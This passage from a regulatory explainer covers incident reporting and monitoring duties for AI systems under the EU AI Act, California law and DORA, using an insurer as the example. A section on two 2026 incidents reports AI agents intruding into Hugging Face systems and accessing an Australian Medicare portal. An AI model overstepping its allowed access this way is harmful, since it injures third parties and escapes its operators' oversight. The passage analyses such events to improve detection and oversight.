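The act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The insurer would be both, but if it bought a finished system from a software company, that company would be the provider.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's abilities, limits and accuracy, and how to read its logs |
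| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and report risks and incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The legal text, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, limits this to logs under the deployer's control. The insurer would therefore have to keep its own traces of each premium, but not the supplier's record of what happened inside the hosted model, which it doesn't control. The same article lets financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal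 governance rules in financial law.

Deployers supply much of the information. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a deployer that discovers a serious incident tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the data a provider analyses may come from deployers or other sources. A provider with 50 deployers could therefore notice that a problem is recurring even if each deployer has seen it only once.

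Article 25(4) may matter more than any of these to an operator who builds on someone else's model. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its outside suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The insurer could use this duty to ask for version notices and fault warnings that it couldn't have negotiated on its own. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added breaches of this duty to those that can lead to fines.

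Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have also been required to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and can't do. Companies can use this documentation to choose a model, but not to learn of faults as they occur.

### How fast a serious incident must be reported

A serious incident is one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Premiums that unlawfully discriminate against one group could count as such a breach.

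The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The usual limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days after a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An engineer who wants to restore an old index should therefore save a copy of the faulty one, which is also needed for diagnosis.

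A report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act goes to the national market surveillance authority, or to the EU's AI Office for most systems built by the same company as their underlying model. Article 73 doesn't require the report to be sent to other deployers. They may hear from the provider under a different article if the provider corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules.

### When the duties apply

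The act was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed this because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 12, 13, 14, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as setting health insurance premiums, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't move their date. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology law tracker, therefore lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. They seem to have little effect yet. The amended Article 111 exempts systems put into service before the main high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. Those rules apply to premium-setting systems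 from December 2027, so on a plain reading no such system has to report before then. An authority could read the two articles differently, and an insurer that waits for a ruling may lack the records it needs.

If the supplier replaces the hosted model after 2027, it is unclear whether the design of the insurer's system has changed significantly. If it has, the insurer would lose its exemption because of another company's update, possibly without knowing about it.

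Much of the supporting work is also late. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on serious incidents by August 2025. It published a draft in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, after the Omnibus. By then, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified their contact points for the act. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which leaves providers three months to use them before the December deadline.

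### A state law and a financial rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, regulates the developers of the largest models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms that depend on outside technology.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | California | DORA |
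|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a very large model | Financial firm |
| To whom | National authority or AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | Financial supervisor |
| About what | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Major technology incidents |
| First deadline | 15 days, sometimes 10 or 2 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and normally 24 hours after noticing it |

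California's law would do little for the claims assistant. Its threshold is so high that a model could misread leaks for months without causing a reportable incident, and any report would go to the state rather than to customers.

DORA is closer to what an operator needs. A financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and the contracts must require the supplier to help during an incident. For critical functions, they must also give the firm the right to audit the supplier and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service. The firm must find out whether the supplier can pass critical work to subcontractors. When a major incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must tell those clients. DORA fits outages better than silent failures, because a firm can classify an incident only after noticing it.

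None of these deadlines is short enough to protect customers while a fault continues. If the insurer decided 2% of its 20,000 daily claims wrongly, it would make 6,000 wrong decisions in 15 days. The laws help authorities investigate and compare incidents, but the insurer still needs to be able to detect a fault itself and contact the supplier directly to stop it.

### Two incidents of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how much time can pass between an event, its discovery and its disclosure. The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

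| Event | Date | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | The Australian government heard about it on 10 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems three days after it ended. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible four days after the disclosure.

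In the Australian case, 84 days passed between the access and the notice to the government. OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first 44 days, and another 10 to 40 days passed after it found out, depending on when in August that was. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware can shorten only the second period, so the operator has to shorten the first through better records and detection.

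Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay. They also differ from the insurer's problem because neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was a customer waiting to hear from its supplier.

### How much to disclose

People who want fuller disclosure argue that the company with the information usually isn't the one that suffers from the fault. If the supplier knows that some summaries have been wrong since Monday and tells the insurer, the insurer can recheck those claims right away. A published account also lets other operators look for the same fault in their own systems, and lets outsiders judge whether a company's safeguards work.

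Suppliers object that a detailed account of a failure can reveal how they build and run their service, and that customers' lawyers will read it too. Strict rules may also discourage companies from looking for failures. If the reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of a failure, a company that monitors less has less to report. Regulators can reduce this incentive by requiring monitoring as well as reports, which is one reason for pairing Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on monitoring, with Article 73, on incident reporting.

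The privacy objection is strongest against sharing complete traces. Removing names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that the times and details of an agent's activity can help someone identify its user. A claim for a flooded kitchen in a small town on a known date could identify a family. Describing an unrepaired flaw also creates a security risk because it can help attackers, but customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

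Most of these objections apply to the details of a fault, and an operator can do a lot without those details. The insurer mainly needs to know when a fault started, which versions it affects, what symptoms it causes and how to check for it. A supplier can tell its customers this privately within hours, without revealing its design or anyone's data, and publish the causes after the repair. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a busy supplier could send so many that nobody reads them. If the notices are machine-readable, the insurer can automatically compare them with its dependency graph and alert an engineer only when a notice concerns a component it uses.

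Private notices don't reach people who have no contract with the operator, even though agents can harm them. The insurer should therefore publish an address where strangers can report problems, and have someone check it at night. If its repair agent sends a builder 500 orders at 3 a.m., the builder may know about the fault hours before the insurer does.
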